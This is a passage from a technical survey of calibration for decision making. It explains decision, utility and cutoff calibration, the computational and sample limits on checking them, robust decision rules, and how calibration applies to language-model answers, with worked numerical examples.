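| Full-distribution calibration | Any loss function with any number of actions. |

For confidence calibration, let β be the loss from abstaining. Answering has a predicted loss of 1 minus the confidence, so the best response is to answer whenever the confidence is above 1 − β. Abstaining always has a loss of β, so predicted and real losses can differ only when the user answers. Decision calibration therefore requires average confidence to equal accuracy among all cases above the threshold, for every possible β. If this holds above 0.7 and above 0.8, it must also hold between 0.7 and 0.8. The same subtraction works for any band, however narrow, which gives confidence calibration. Conversely, if accuracy equals confidence at each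 level, then average confidence equals accuracy above any threshold.

The two patient types with confidence 0.6 show how weak the no-regret guarantee can be. The answer "disease 1" is right 20 per cent of the time and "disease 2" always, and both types are equally common. If abstaining has a loss of 0.5, the best response is to answer for everyone, with a predicted and actual loss of 0.4. A doctor who abstained after "disease 1" and answered after "disease 2" would lose only 0.25. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which compares the best response only with other best responses in this family. Those all treat equal confidences alike, so the doctor's better rule is not among them.

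Classwise calibration matches decisions that depend on a single outcome. Suppose that deferring to a specialist carries a loss of 1, a false positive for melanoma a loss of 2, and a false negative a loss of 10. It is then best to declare melanoma when its probability is above 0.5, rule it out below 0.1, and defer in between. This rule uses only the probability of melanoma, and the loss depends only on whether melanoma is present, so how the model divides the remaining probability doesn't matter. The bettor's ticket is not this kind of decision because its value depends on two outcomes in opposite ways.

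For full-distribution calibration, the proof uses a decision in which the user reports a whole distribution and is scored by log loss, so there are as many actions as probability vectors. The best response is to report the model's own vector. Each vector therefore leads to a different action, so no two vectors fall in the same group and errors at different vectors cannot cancel.

### Why a limit on the number of actions helps

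Real users rarely have that many options. A doctor, for example, may choose between treating, waiting and ordering another test. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider all losses with at most K actions. Below, C is the number of outcomes.

The predicted loss of an action is a weighted sum of the outcome probabilities, with the losses as weights. A flat boundary therefore separates the probability vectors where one action is better from those where another is. The best response divides the space of probability vectors into at most K regions with flat boundaries. Every case within a region gets the same action, so only the average prediction error in that region affects the user's loss estimate.

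This turns a condition on infinitely many losses into one about regions. With the outcome Y written as a vector of zeros and a one, a model is decision calibrated to within ε if

Σₐ ‖E[(Y − p(X)) × 1(δ(p(X)) = a)]‖ ≤ ε

for every way of cutting the space into K such regions. The indicator 1(…) selects the cases that get action a, and ‖…‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of its summed squares. In the six forecasts, the largest value is 0.047 for two actions. With six actions, every vector can have its own region, and the value rises to 0.141, the full average error.

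The same tolerance ε gives a much weaker guarantee when there are many outcomes, because it is relative to the size of the losses, measured by the Euclidean length of each action's list of losses. If every loss is 1 or −1, that length is √C for C outcomes, or 2.6 for seven outcomes and 31.6 for 1,000. With ε = 0.01, the predicted loss could then be off by 0.026 with seven outcomes and by 0.32 with 1,000.

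Limiting the number of actions weakens the calibration requirement only if some error is tolerated. If the errors average to zero on each side of every flat cut, the Cramér–Wold theorem, a standard result in probability theory, implies that they average to zero at every vector. Exact decision calibration for two actions is therefore the same as full-distribution calibration. A tolerance makes the requirement weaker by allowing errors that are scattered over many vectors. In the model that always produces the same outcome after each vector, a flat cut typically groups a huge number of vectors whose errors point in unrelated directions and nearly cancel. Someone with only two actions would therefore hardly suffer from that model's miscalibration, which no modest sample can detect.

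Zhao and colleagues prove that, with K actions and C outcomes, N held-out cases determine the error to within about K^(3/2) × C/√N, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A precision of ε therefore requires about K³C²/ε² cases. For three actions and ε = 0.1, this is about 130,000 cases with seven outcomes and 2.7 billion with 1,000. The requirement grows far more slowly than an exponential in C, but the bound gives no practical assurance for a classifier with many outcomes.

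If a model meets the condition exactly for K actions, each user can simplify the model's forecasts. After choosing a loss function, the user can replace each forecast vector with the average vector of all cases that get the same action. The new forecasts use at most K different vectors, have full-distribution calibration, and lead to the same actions as before. For example, a hospital with three options could tell its staff how often each disease occurs among the patients it decides to treat. Another hospital with different options would group the same forecasts differently.

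### Correcting the forecasts region by region

The recalibration algorithm repeats four steps on held-out data:

1. Search for the division into K regions that gives the largest total error.
2. Stop if that total is at most ε.
3. Otherwise, compute the average difference between outcomes and forecasts in each region.
4. Add that difference to every forecast in the region, moving any result that is no longer a valid probability vector to the nearest valid one.

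For the six forecasts and two actions, one of the worst cuts separates (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) from the rest. The algorithm replaces that vector with (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the true outcome frequencies for that forecast. In the other five vectors, the first outcome's probability is on average 0.02 too low and the second's 0.02 too high, so the algorithm raises the first by 0.02 and lowers the second by 0.02 in each. The first ticket is now worth 0.4 at the replaced vector and less at the other five, and the bettor no longer buys it. The Brier score falls from 0.54 to 0.536.

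As with multicalibration, every correction lowers the squared error, so the process must end. Suppose region a contains a share mₐ of the cases and its correction has length gₐ. The total error is the sum of mₐgₐ, and the correction lowers the Brier score by the sum of mₐgₐ². Zhao and colleagues show that this reduction is at least ε²/K whenever the total error exceeds ε, where K is the number of actions. The score starts no higher than 2, so O(K/ε²) steps are enough. With three actions and ε = 0.1, the limit is 600 steps. If the regions do not overlap, each step lowers the score by at least ε², because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. This removes the factor K and reduces the limit to 200 steps.

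### Skin lesions and ImageNet

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions in seven categories. Their network was right about 90 per cent of the time. They used 15 per cent of the images for recalibration and 10 per cent for testing, and applied temperature scaling before every other method because this improved all of them.

One test used a medically motivated loss function with two actions, treating or not treating. The loss was high for leaving a malignant lesion untreated and moderate for treating a harmless one. Before decision recalibration, the actual loss was generally much higher than the loss a hospital would have calculated from the forecasts. Afterwards, the two almost matched.

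A broader test used 500 random loss functions with three actions, drawing the loss for each combination of outcome and action from a normal distribution. The gap between predicted and real loss was divided by the size of the loss function. Both the average gap and the largest of the 500 fell by more than with Dirichlet calibration, and the algorithm needed only about five steps. The real losses also improved slightly. Accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points on average, and the squared error fell by 0.010. With five actions, overfitting began earlier.

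The ImageNet experiments used standard pretrained networks, recalibrated on 40,000 images and tested on another 10,000, with between 10 and 1,000 outcomes. With ten outcomes, both Dirichlet calibration and decision recalibration reduced the gap. With 1,000, the gap for Dirichlet calibration was too large to fit on the chart. Decision recalibration still reduced the gap, but the benefit was smaller, and the algorithm took more steps and overfitted more easily. Accuracy rose by 0.30 points on average.

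These results support accurate loss estimates better than they support no regret, because the tests paired each loss with its own best response and did not compare that response with other decision rules. The definition also limits the largest gap among all losses, which can be well above the largest gap among 500 random ones. Real losses are not random either. A hospital's losses tend to separate malignant conditions from harmless ones, so the treatment example is more relevant than the 500 random losses, even though it is only one loss.

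### Enough data, but too much computation

Zhao and colleagues describe decision calibration as efficient in both data and time, but Gopalan and colleagues point out that the main theorem bounds only the amount of data needed. The theorem assumes that the algorithm can complete its first step, finding the worst division into regions, and does not bound how long that step takes.

With three outcomes, the probability vectors lie in a plane, and a straight line can divide 1,500 of them in about 1.1 million ways, few enough for a computer to check them all. With seven outcomes there are about 10^16 ways, even for two actions, so the search needs a more efficient method.

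Gopalan and colleagues prove that no fast method is likely to exist in general. The difficulty comes from agnostic learning of halfspaces, the same learning problem that rules out hard-threshold tests on sets of outcomes. The task is to find a flat boundary between points labelled +1 and −1 when none separates them perfectly. In their proof, they convert every such problem into a question about calibration.

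Each point x is itself a probability vector. The proof turns it into a forecast by dividing it by 3 and adding 1/3 to each of the first two outcomes. For example, the point (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) becomes the forecast (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). If the label is +1, the true probability of the first outcome is 1/3 higher than forecast and that of the second is 1/3 lower. If the label is −1, the reverse is true. These errors add up on one side of a flat boundary only if the boundary predicts the labels. A fast method for finding a region with a large average error would therefore also solve the learning problem quickly.

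The result holds even when high precision isn't required. It covers models with a calibration error of nearly 1/3, and it rules out even an algorithm that only has to find some region with a very small but detectable error. Hegazy and colleagues cite it when they say that measuring decision calibration is intractable even for two actions. Their alternative, utility calibration, guarantees only that users can trust their predicted utility, not that their decisions are optimal.

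Zhao and colleagues had anticipated the computational problem with a softmax relaxation. Instead of assigning each vector q to one region, it gives region a the weight

exp(⟨q, wₐ⟩) / Σ_b exp(⟨q, w_b⟩)

where each region has its own adjustable list of numbers wₐ. The weights change gradually with these numbers, so gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, can search for a large error. As the numbers grow, the soft regions approach hard ones. A model that passes the soft test for all possible numbers therefore also passes the original test.

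Gradient descent may stop before it finds the largest error. Gopalan and colleagues object that the method has no guarantee of correctness or speed, and that their hardness result makes such a guarantee unlikely. The objection holds for certification, because a search that finds no error does not prove that a model is decision calibrated. It matters less for recalibration, because correcting an error that the search finds and fresh data confirm still improves the forecasts. The experiments on skin lesions and ImageNet used this heuristic search.

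Gopalan and colleagues propose projected smooth calibration, whose tests an algorithm can search. But under this definition, users who act at a sharp threshold lose the exact guarantee for the cases on each side of it.

### Smoothed decisions and nonlinear losses

Tang and colleagues instead assume that the user follows a quantal response, a model from economics in which the probability of choosing action a is proportional to exp(−β × predicted loss of a). A larger β makes the user respond more sharply to differences in predicted loss, which brings the behaviour closer to the exact best response. With β = 10, the bettor would buy the first ticket 62 per cent of the time at the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), where it seems worth 0.05 more than its price. The bettor would still buy it 18 per cent of the time at (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), where it seems worth 0.15 less than its price.

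This resembles the softmax relaxation but has a different purpose. Zhao and colleagues soften the regions to make the search easier, and they let the regions become as sharp as necessary. Tang and colleagues fix β, and their guarantee is for people who actually choose in this way.

They need smooth responses because they also want to cover nonlinear losses. When a model forecasts a probability for each of a list of outcomes, the expected loss is always a weighted sum of those probabilities. But when the outcome is a quantity and the model forecasts only its average, the same forecast can be consistent with different expected losses. Suppose someone's benefit from a good equals the amount supplied, up to a maximum of 0.5. A guaranteed supply of 0.5 gives a benefit of 0.5. An equal chance of 0 or 1 has the same average supply but an average benefit of only 0.25.

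The usual remedy is to forecast the averages of several functions of the outcome, called features, chosen so that every relevant loss is a weighted sum of them. If the benefit can stop growing at any point, no finite number of features is enough. The amount of data needed must then be independent of the number of features, m.

This is impossible for exact best responses. Tang and colleagues prove that any method for checking decision calibration then needs a number of cases at least proportional to √m. As in the lower bound for full-distribution calibration, the proof compares a calibrated model with one whose errors show only when a forecast repeats. There are m equally common forecasts, and at each one the miscalibrated model is either always slightly too high or always slightly too low. Because the forecasts lie in m different directions, for any pattern of errors there is a user with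 two actions whose flat decision boundary separates the forecasts that are too low from those that are too high. The requirement is no obstacle for 1,000 outcomes, where √m is about 32, but with infinitely many features no sample is large enough.

With a fixed β, a small change in the predicted losses changes the user's behaviour only slightly, so a boundary can no longer pick out an arbitrary set of forecasts in this way. The number of cases needed then depends on the number of actions, the size of the losses, β and ε, but not on m. Ignoring the other quantities, the recalibration algorithm of Tang and colleagues needs about 1/ε⁴ cases for a tolerance of ε, or 10,000 at ε = 0.1. They also adapted Zhao and colleagues' softened algorithm. The original version's correction step inverts a matrix that can be close to singular, so small sampling errors can produce huge corrections. The adapted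 version prevents this by penalising large corrections, but it needs about 1/ε⁶ cases, or a million at ε = 0.1.

The model keeps a list of past outcomes, each with a weight that depends on the new case, so it never has to store infinitely many features. To estimate the loss of an action, it computes the loss that the action would have had for each stored outcome and takes the weighted sum.

Smoothing a user's choices raises the limit on regret from 2ε to 2ε + (log K + 1)/β, because a user who sometimes picks the second-best action loses something even with perfect forecasts. With three actions and losses between 0 and 1, keeping the extra term below 0.05 requires a β of about 42. In Tang and colleagues' analysis, the number of cases needed to find an error grows with β⁴, which is about 3 million at that β. A "dimension-free" guarantee can therefore still require many cases when users respond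 sharply.

Their work also does not remove the computational difficulty. The algorithm runs in polynomial time only if it can call a routine that finds a loss and a decision rule with a large error. With two actions, a quantal response is an S-shaped function of one weighted sum of the probabilities. This is much like the smooth tests that Gopalan and colleagues can search, so a moderate β should make this search easier. No comparable general method exists for many actions and a large β.

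The theory is much more developed for only two outcomes. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) studies how much a user could gain by adjusting the forecasts with a function from a limited class, and determines when one can measure that gain efficiently. It leaves the case of many outcomes open, and in 2025 Gopalan and Hu also listed efficient and meaningful calibration for many outcomes as an unsolved question.

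All these difficulties arise because the forecaster does not know the user's loss function. A hospital that knows its losses and has held-out cases with confirmed diagnoses can skip the search and apply its decision rule to those cases, then compare the average predicted loss with the average actual loss. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the model is calibrated, the two averages will typically differ by at most 0.016 by chance over 1,000 cases, however many outcomes there are. The hospital can check a few rival rules in the same way. A user without such data has to rely on the forecaster's guarantee or choose a decision rule that is robust to the errors that guarantee allows.

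## Acting on forecasts whose guarantee is only partial

Suppose a hospital has no outcome data of its own and knows only that a model passed certain calibration tests. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, work out how it should act. They start from all the realities that the tests leave possible. A reality here is a function q that gives, for each forecast v, the outcome frequencies q(v) among the cases that received it. The possible realities are those that satisfy

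E[h(p(X)) × (q(p(X)) − p(X))] = 0

for every test h that the model passed. The robust rule is the way of turning forecasts into actions that has the highest expected utility in the worst of these realities. Utility is the payoff from an action once the outcome is known, so it is the opposite of a loss.

If the model passed every conceivable test, the forecasts must be exactly right, and the robust rule is to choose the best response to them. If it passed none, every reality is possible, and the robust rule is to ignore the forecast and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

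### A case with four forecasts

A model predicts a probability of illness of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.6, each for a quarter of patients. Treating has a utility of 0.6 for every patient. Waiting has a utility of 1 for a healthy patient and 0 for an ill one, so waiting is better when the probability of illness is below 0.4. The best response is to wait at 0.1 and 0.3 and treat at 0.5 and 0.6, with a predicted average utility of (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.6)/4 = 0.7.

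| What the hospital knows | Robust rule | Its utility in the worst reality | Best response in the worst reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | treat everyone | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| The average forecast is right | wait for everyone | 0.625 | 0.425 |
| The average forecast is right among patients it would treat, and among those it would not | best response | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Every forecast is right | best response | 0.7 | 0.7 |

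In the second row, the hospital knows that 37.5 per cent of patients are ill but not which ones. Waiting for everyone has a utility of 0.625 whichever patients are ill. The best response could do much worse, because the illness might be concentrated among patients with low forecasts, with frequencies of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 from the lowest forecast to the highest.

In the third row, the frequencies at 0.1 and 0.3 must add up to 0.4, and those at 0.5 and 0.6 must add up to 1.1. Individual forecasts can still be wrong, but the best response has a utility of 0.7 for all frequencies that satisfy these two constraints.

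For any finite list of tests, the robust action is the best response to a pessimistic belief, and convex optimisation can find that belief. If the tests show only that the average forecast in each of several bins is right, the pessimistic belief for any forecast is the average of its bin. The user should therefore ignore differences between forecasts in the same bin.

### When trusting the forecast is the robust rule

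The third row illustrates the main result of Kiyani and colleagues. A decision with m actions has m decision-calibration conditions, one for each action, which requires the average error to be zero among the cases that get that action. Once the tests include these m conditions, the best response is the robust rule, and further tests do not change this.

Under the m conditions, the best response achieves its predicted utility in every possible reality. In one of those realities, the forecasts are exactly right, and no rule can beat the best response there. So no other rule can have a better worst case.

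One model can also serve several users if it passes the tests for all of them. For twenty hospitals with three options each, the tests would check at most 60 conditions.

Earlier work on decision calibration guaranteed no swap regret, meaning that a user could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, such as waiting wherever they had treated. This guarantee does not cover rules that distinguish between forecasts leading to the same action. The new result compares the best response with every rule based on the forecast, but only in the worst case.

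Suppose the true frequencies are 0.2 when the forecast is 0.5 and 0.9 when it is 0.6, which the conditions allow. Waiting at a forecast of 0.5 would then raise the hospital's utility from 0.7 to 0.75. If the two frequencies were swapped, the same change would lower it to 0.575. A hospital that cannot tell which case it is in has good reason to follow the forecast, but one with outcome data might find a better rule. Full-distribution calibration would rule out any such improvement.

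The bettor who relied on the six forecasts did not have these conditions. Top-label and classwise calibration do not rule out the actual frequencies, under which every purchase of the ticket priced at 0.45 loses money on average. The robust rule is therefore never to buy it.

The theorem assumes a finite number of actions and a utility that is linear in the forecast, as expected utility is when the forecast gives a probability for each outcome. It also assumes that the conditions hold exactly. If they hold only approximately, with each average error at most ε, the best response falls short of the best worst-case utility by at most an amount proportional to mε.

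Kiyani and colleagues tested the robust rule on two data sets where the outcome is one number between 0 and 1. The user chose a staffing level for a bicycle-hire scheme or an investment level for Californian housing. The only guarantee was that errors are uncorrelated with the forecast, which follows from fully training a network with a linear last layer on squared error. The table gives average utilities.

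| Test data | Bicycles: best response | Bicycles: robust rule | Housing: best response | Housing: robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Altered to hurt the robust rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Altered to hurt the best response | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The robust rule did 2 to 4 per cent worse on unaltered data and 5 to 7 per cent better in the bottom row. The researchers constructed the altered outcomes to be as harmful as the test allows, so the experiment confirms the theory but does not show how often real data change in this way. It did not include forecasts over several outcomes.

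### Testable and actionable measures

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for a measure of calibration error. A measure is testable if a finite sample can reliably show whether it is small, and actionable if a small value guarantees something about decisions.

For yes-or-no forecasts, the two best-known measures are each either actionable or testable, but not both in general. The exact calibration error is actionable because it limits how much a user could gain by reinterpreting the forecasts, but it is testable only if the model gives a limited number of different forecasts. The distance to the nearest calibrated predictor is testable but not actionable. For example, suppose an airline cancels flights when the forecast chance of a storm is at least 0.75. The forecast is 0.74 on three quarters of days,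 when a storm always comes, and 0.76 on the rest, when none does. A constant forecast of 0.75 would be calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.01, yet the airline cancels flights only on the days without storms.

Their alternative is the cutoff calibration error, the largest value of

|E[(Y − p(X)) × 1(p(X) ∈ I)]|

over all intervals I. In the airline example it is 0.75 × 0.26 = 0.195, from the days with a forecast of 0.74. If the error is δ, a user who acts above some threshold could gain at most 2δ by adjusting the forecasts without changing their order. A sample of n cases determines the error to within about 22/√n with 95 per cent confidence. This worst-case bound requires 200,000 cases for a precision of 0.05, but it holds for any data distribution.

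Recalibration methods also differ on this measure. Isotonic regression reduces the cutoff error towards zero as data accumulate. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, can leave an error that no amount of data removes. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, and shows that it is both testable and actionable.

### Checking the utility of one decision

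Hegazy and colleagues extend the cutoff error to any number of outcomes by checking predicted utility instead of a probability. Let û be the utility that a user expects from the forecast and u the utility that the user then gets. The utility calibration error is the largest value of

|E[(u − û) × 1(û ∈ I)]|

over all intervals I. However many outcomes there are, each forecast gives one number û. The sampling error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, with constants that do not depend on the number of outcomes.

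In two of the six forecasts, where the predicted value of the bettor's ticket is 0.2 or 0.3, the ticket is worth 0.1 more than predicted. These two make up a third of all cases, so they give an error of 0.033, and no other interval has a larger error. The check therefore detects the miscalibration. As with the cutoff error, adjusting the predicted values without changing their order could gain the bettor at most twice this amount, or 0.067 per forecast. The actual gain from never buying is 0.008.

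### Errors that cancel between branches

Futami, Huang and Takeuchi objected to this check in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (September 2026). They consider outcomes arranged in a tree, such as diseases grouped by type and then by severity. They prove that the error in predicted utility is a sum of contributions, one from each branching point, and that these can cancel each other out.

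For example, suppose a drug has a utility of 1 for a severe infection and 0 otherwise. For a group of patients, the model predicts a 40 per cent chance of infection and a 50 per cent chance that an infection is severe. In fact, 50 per cent have an infection and 40 per cent of the infections are severe. The predicted utility (0.4 × 0.5) and the actual utility (0.5 × 0.4) are both 0.2, so the utility calibration error is zero. The upper branch (infection or not) contributes (0.5 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.05 and the lower branch (severe or not) contributes 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.05, which cancel.

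These errors do not affect the average benefit of giving this group the drug, but they matter to someone who isolates every infected patient or wants to know which part of the model to correct. Adding isolation as a second utility would expose the error in the upper branch. But Futami and colleagues point out that checking utilities for whole groups of outcomes does not generally verify the probabilities within each group.

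The proposed repair, hierarchical utility calibration, measures each branching point's contribution separately and reports the largest. In the example, this error is 0.05. The ordinary utility calibration error is at most the hierarchical error multiplied by the number of branching points that affect the utility. A correction algorithm, HUC-Boost, adjusts the probabilities at one faulty branching point at a time without changing the other branches. Each step lowers the log loss, so the process must end.

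In a simulation with eight outcomes, correcting only the total utility error left the hierarchical error in place, while HUC-Boost reduced both. The advantage was much smaller on photographs of 30 species, where HUC-Boost reduced the hierarchical error from 0.125 to 0.034 and correcting only the total reduced it to 0.036. That difference is well within the variation between models and data splits. Correcting only the total can miss errors that cancel each other out, but large cancellations may be uncommon in practice. HUC-Boost also requires a fixed tree and a list of utilities chosen in advance.

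### The loss from miscalibration over all decisions

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure the harm from miscalibrated forecasts using calibration decision loss, the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain by replacing each forecast with the outcome frequency observed for it.

In their example, a forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance of rain on half of all days and 60 per cent on the other half, when the true frequencies are 20 and 80 per cent. The calibration error is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance is at least 50 per cent loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not change their decisions. Someone with a threshold of 30 per cent loses by carrying an umbrella on days when the true chance is only 20 per cent. The calibration decision loss covers both users. It always lies between the square of the calibration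 error and twice the error, so here it is between 0.04 and 0.4.

In online forecasting with two outcomes, Hu and Wu give an algorithm whose loss after T rounds is at most about log(T)/√T. No algorithm can reduce ordinary calibration error that fast. The advantage appears only in long sequences, since the bound is still 0.014 after a million rounds, ignoring constants.

Measuring the loss of an existing model is harder. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any finite sample, all the forecasts differ. If the user reports a probability and the payoff falls with its squared error, each forecast leads to a different action. With hindsight, the user could have swapped each action for the outcome that followed, so the swap regret in the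 sample is at least 1/9, however large the sample. Therefore, no measure can both limit swap regret for every best-responding user and approach zero on samples from every calibrated forecaster.

Rossellini and colleagues avoid this by considering only adjustments that preserve the order of the forecasts. They argue that nobody would take an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20 and 50 per cent. Bairaktari and colleagues object that this overlooks general over- or underconfidence. Their example is poor because changing 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.4 preserves the order. The airline is a better example because its best correction reverses the order.

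One solution is for the user to round the forecast randomly to a grid before choosing the best action, so that many cases share each rounded forecast. If the soft-binned calibration decision loss is 0.05, the grid has steps of 1/32. A forecast of 0.7 becomes 22/32 with probability 0.6 and 23/32 with probability 0.4, which keeps the average at 0.7. The swap regret is then at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 for any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1.

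The error in estimating this measure from T cases shrinks as 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is faster than the 1/T^(1/3) rate for binned calibration error. In the paper's experiments, estimates of this measure varied the least in most settings. Unlike the cutoff error, it also tracked swap regret when the best correction changed the order of the forecasts.

### Two outcomes or many

Much of this theory has not been extended beyond yes-or-no forecasts.

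| Work | Two outcomes or many |
|---|---|
| Kiyani and colleagues, robust rules | many in theory, one number in the experiments |
| Rossellini and colleagues, cutoff error | two |
| Hegazy and colleagues, utility calibration | many |
| Futami and colleagues, hierarchical version | many, in a fixed tree |
| Hu and Wu, calibration decision loss | many for computing the loss, two for the bounds and the online algorithm |
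| Bairaktari and colleagues, soft-binned version | two |

Most results for many outcomes require naming the decision first. But Hu and Wu give a linear program that computes the loss over all decisions for any number of outcomes, though it needs the outcome frequencies for each forecast vector, which a modest sample from a neural network cannot provide.

### Named decisions and unknown users

The case for certifying named decisions is that it takes much less data. A model may not need to forecast every probability. Finocchiaro, Ganson and Khurana (2026), in *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks*, study decisions whose actions form a sequence, such as waiting, medicating and operating, where the boundaries between neighboring actions stay apart. One continuous score is enough to choose among these actions, so 20 bins on that score can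 replace the 92,378 rounded probability vectors for ten outcomes. Naming the most likely of three outcomes is not a decision of this kind, because the regions for the three answers all meet where the probabilities are equal.

Evidence that forecasts are reliable for one decision gives little assurance that they are reliable for another. Users need a new check when the consequences of their choices change or when they gain a new option.

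*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, when users are not yet known, decisions be weighted by how likely they are to arise and models ranked by their average utility. It proves that calibration error cannot produce such a ranking for yes-or-no decisions. The umbrella example shows why. The forecaster who says 40 or 60 per cent leads to the right choice on 80 per cent of days, despite a calibration error of 0.2. One who always says 50 per cent has an error of zero but leads to the right choice on only half of days.

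The Brier score corresponds to an average that gives equal weight to every ratio between the costs of false positives and false negatives. Schneider and colleagues call this weighting pathological because in medicine a missed disease is usually much worse than unnecessary treatment. That is a good reason to change the weights for a medical model, but equal weights are a reasonable default when nothing is known about the users.

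With two outcomes, a single recalibration can also work for decision makers with different losses. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* proves that isotonic regression does nearly as well as the best order-preserving adjustment for every proper loss at once.

With many outcomes, the best recalibration method depends on what users value. Hegazy and colleagues compared methods for a vision transformer on ImageNet, using 1,500 random utility functions of each of two kinds. Vector scaling did best when utility depended on how highly the model had ranked the true class, but it did worst among the recalibration methods when each class had a fixed value to the user.

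If each outcome has a fixed value to the user, a held-out set roughly proportional in size to the number of outcomes is enough to estimate the error accurately for every such utility, so a provider does not have to predict which utilities its users will have. Checking a particular user's utility is also quick. It is therefore most practical to certify the decisions that are already known and keep the held-out set for checking new ones on request.

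## Language models: one confident answer or a distribution over answers

An image classifier assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. A language model writes text, so anyone testing its calibration must first decide what counts as an outcome.

The smallest unit that could count as an answer is the token, the word or piece of a word that the model produces at each step. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities. But several strings can share one meaning, as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore maps each string to a meaning and adds up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning. Grouping strings this way can change the top answer. If the three Paris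 strings have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and "Rome" has 0.4, the most likely string is "Rome" but the most likely meaning is Paris, with a confidence of 0.6.

Calibrated probabilities for tokens do not guarantee calibrated probabilities for meanings. Suppose Spain wins every match against France, and half of all reports put this as "Spain beat France" and half as "France lost to Spain". A model names either team first with probability 0.5, then continues with "beat" or "lost to" with probability 0.5 each, whichever team it named. Each team comes first in half of the reports, and half of the reports use "beat", so the token forecasts are calibrated. But the model gives a Spanish win a probability of 0.5, although Spain always wins. The forecast for "beat" is too low after "Spain" and too high after "France", and the two errors cancel because both cases received the same forecast.

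### Four sources of probabilities

| Source | What it provides | What one can test |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | the whole vector, if a single token gives the answer | every notion, for a fixed list of options |
| Repeated sampling | the share of samples with each meaning | confidence calibration, and the second and lower ranks |
| Stated confidence | one number for one answer | confidence calibration |
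| Stated list with probabilities | one number for each listed answer | confidence calibration, lower ranks and sets; every notion, if the list is complete and the same in each case |

Open-ended questions limit which kinds of calibration can be used, because the possible answers change from one question to the next. Classwise and top-label calibration require the same outcome to recur in many cases, as "draw" does in football forecasts, but an answer like "Paris" is possible for very few questions. Confidence calibration can still be used because it doesn't require outcomes to recur.

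Each source also has practical limits. Many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities. Sampling requires many answers to each question and can still miss unlikely ones. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in 50 samples. A stated confidence gives no information about the alternatives, even when corrected within groups of questions.

The probabilities a model lists depend on its instructions. The forecasting prompt in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) asks for a number between 0 and 1 for each listed outcome but does not ask for the numbers to sum to 1. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) requires football forecasts to sum to 1 and rescales small deviations. It also collects an overall confidence from each model, but does not treat this as the probability that the model's chosen result is right.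 A stated confidence and the highest probability in a stated list are therefore different measurements, and results for one need not hold for the other.

Even with token probabilities, someone has to decide which text counts as which answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) maps complete responses to a finite list of states and accounts for text that matches none of them. It finds that uncertainty about words differs from uncertainty about the states.

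### What training rewards

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in existing text by minimizing log loss. Suppose three continuations occur in proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an expected log loss of 0.90, using natural logarithms. One that gives (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has an expected loss of 1.26. Because log loss is strictly proper, the expected loss rises even if only the split between the second and third continuations is wrong.

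Many developers then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to increase its reward. Here the three answers are correct with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a model that gives these answers with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃ receives an average reward of 0.6q₁ + 0.3q₂ + 0.1q₃. Answering in the true proportions yields 0.46, while the maximum, 0.6, requires always giving the first answer and assigning the other two no probability.

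One remedy is to have the model also state its confidence in its answer, and to subtract the squared error of that confidence from the reward. The model then does best by stating its true chance of being right, 0.6 in this example. But this only rewards accurate confidence in one answer, so the split between the other two still has no effect.

### When calibration carries over to answers

A base model, which has had only pretraining, may be calibrated over meanings even though it isn't trained to be. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why by extending the argument that links low loss to multicalibration in large networks. If meanings that the model gives 70 per cent probability were right only 60 per cent of the time, lowering the probability of every string with those meanings would reduce the log loss. Pretraining should already have made this change if it is easy to learn.

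They prove that a model is confidence calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. The rest of the argument is a conjecture with partial proofs. To make the adjustment, a model that writes one token at a time must be able to predict, before its first token, how likely it is to give each answer. A model could plausibly do this for a question about a capital city, but much less plausibly for a long calculation.

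The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, or when the model writes out its reasoning first. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 responses to each question and measured the model's confidence as the share of responses with the most common meaning.

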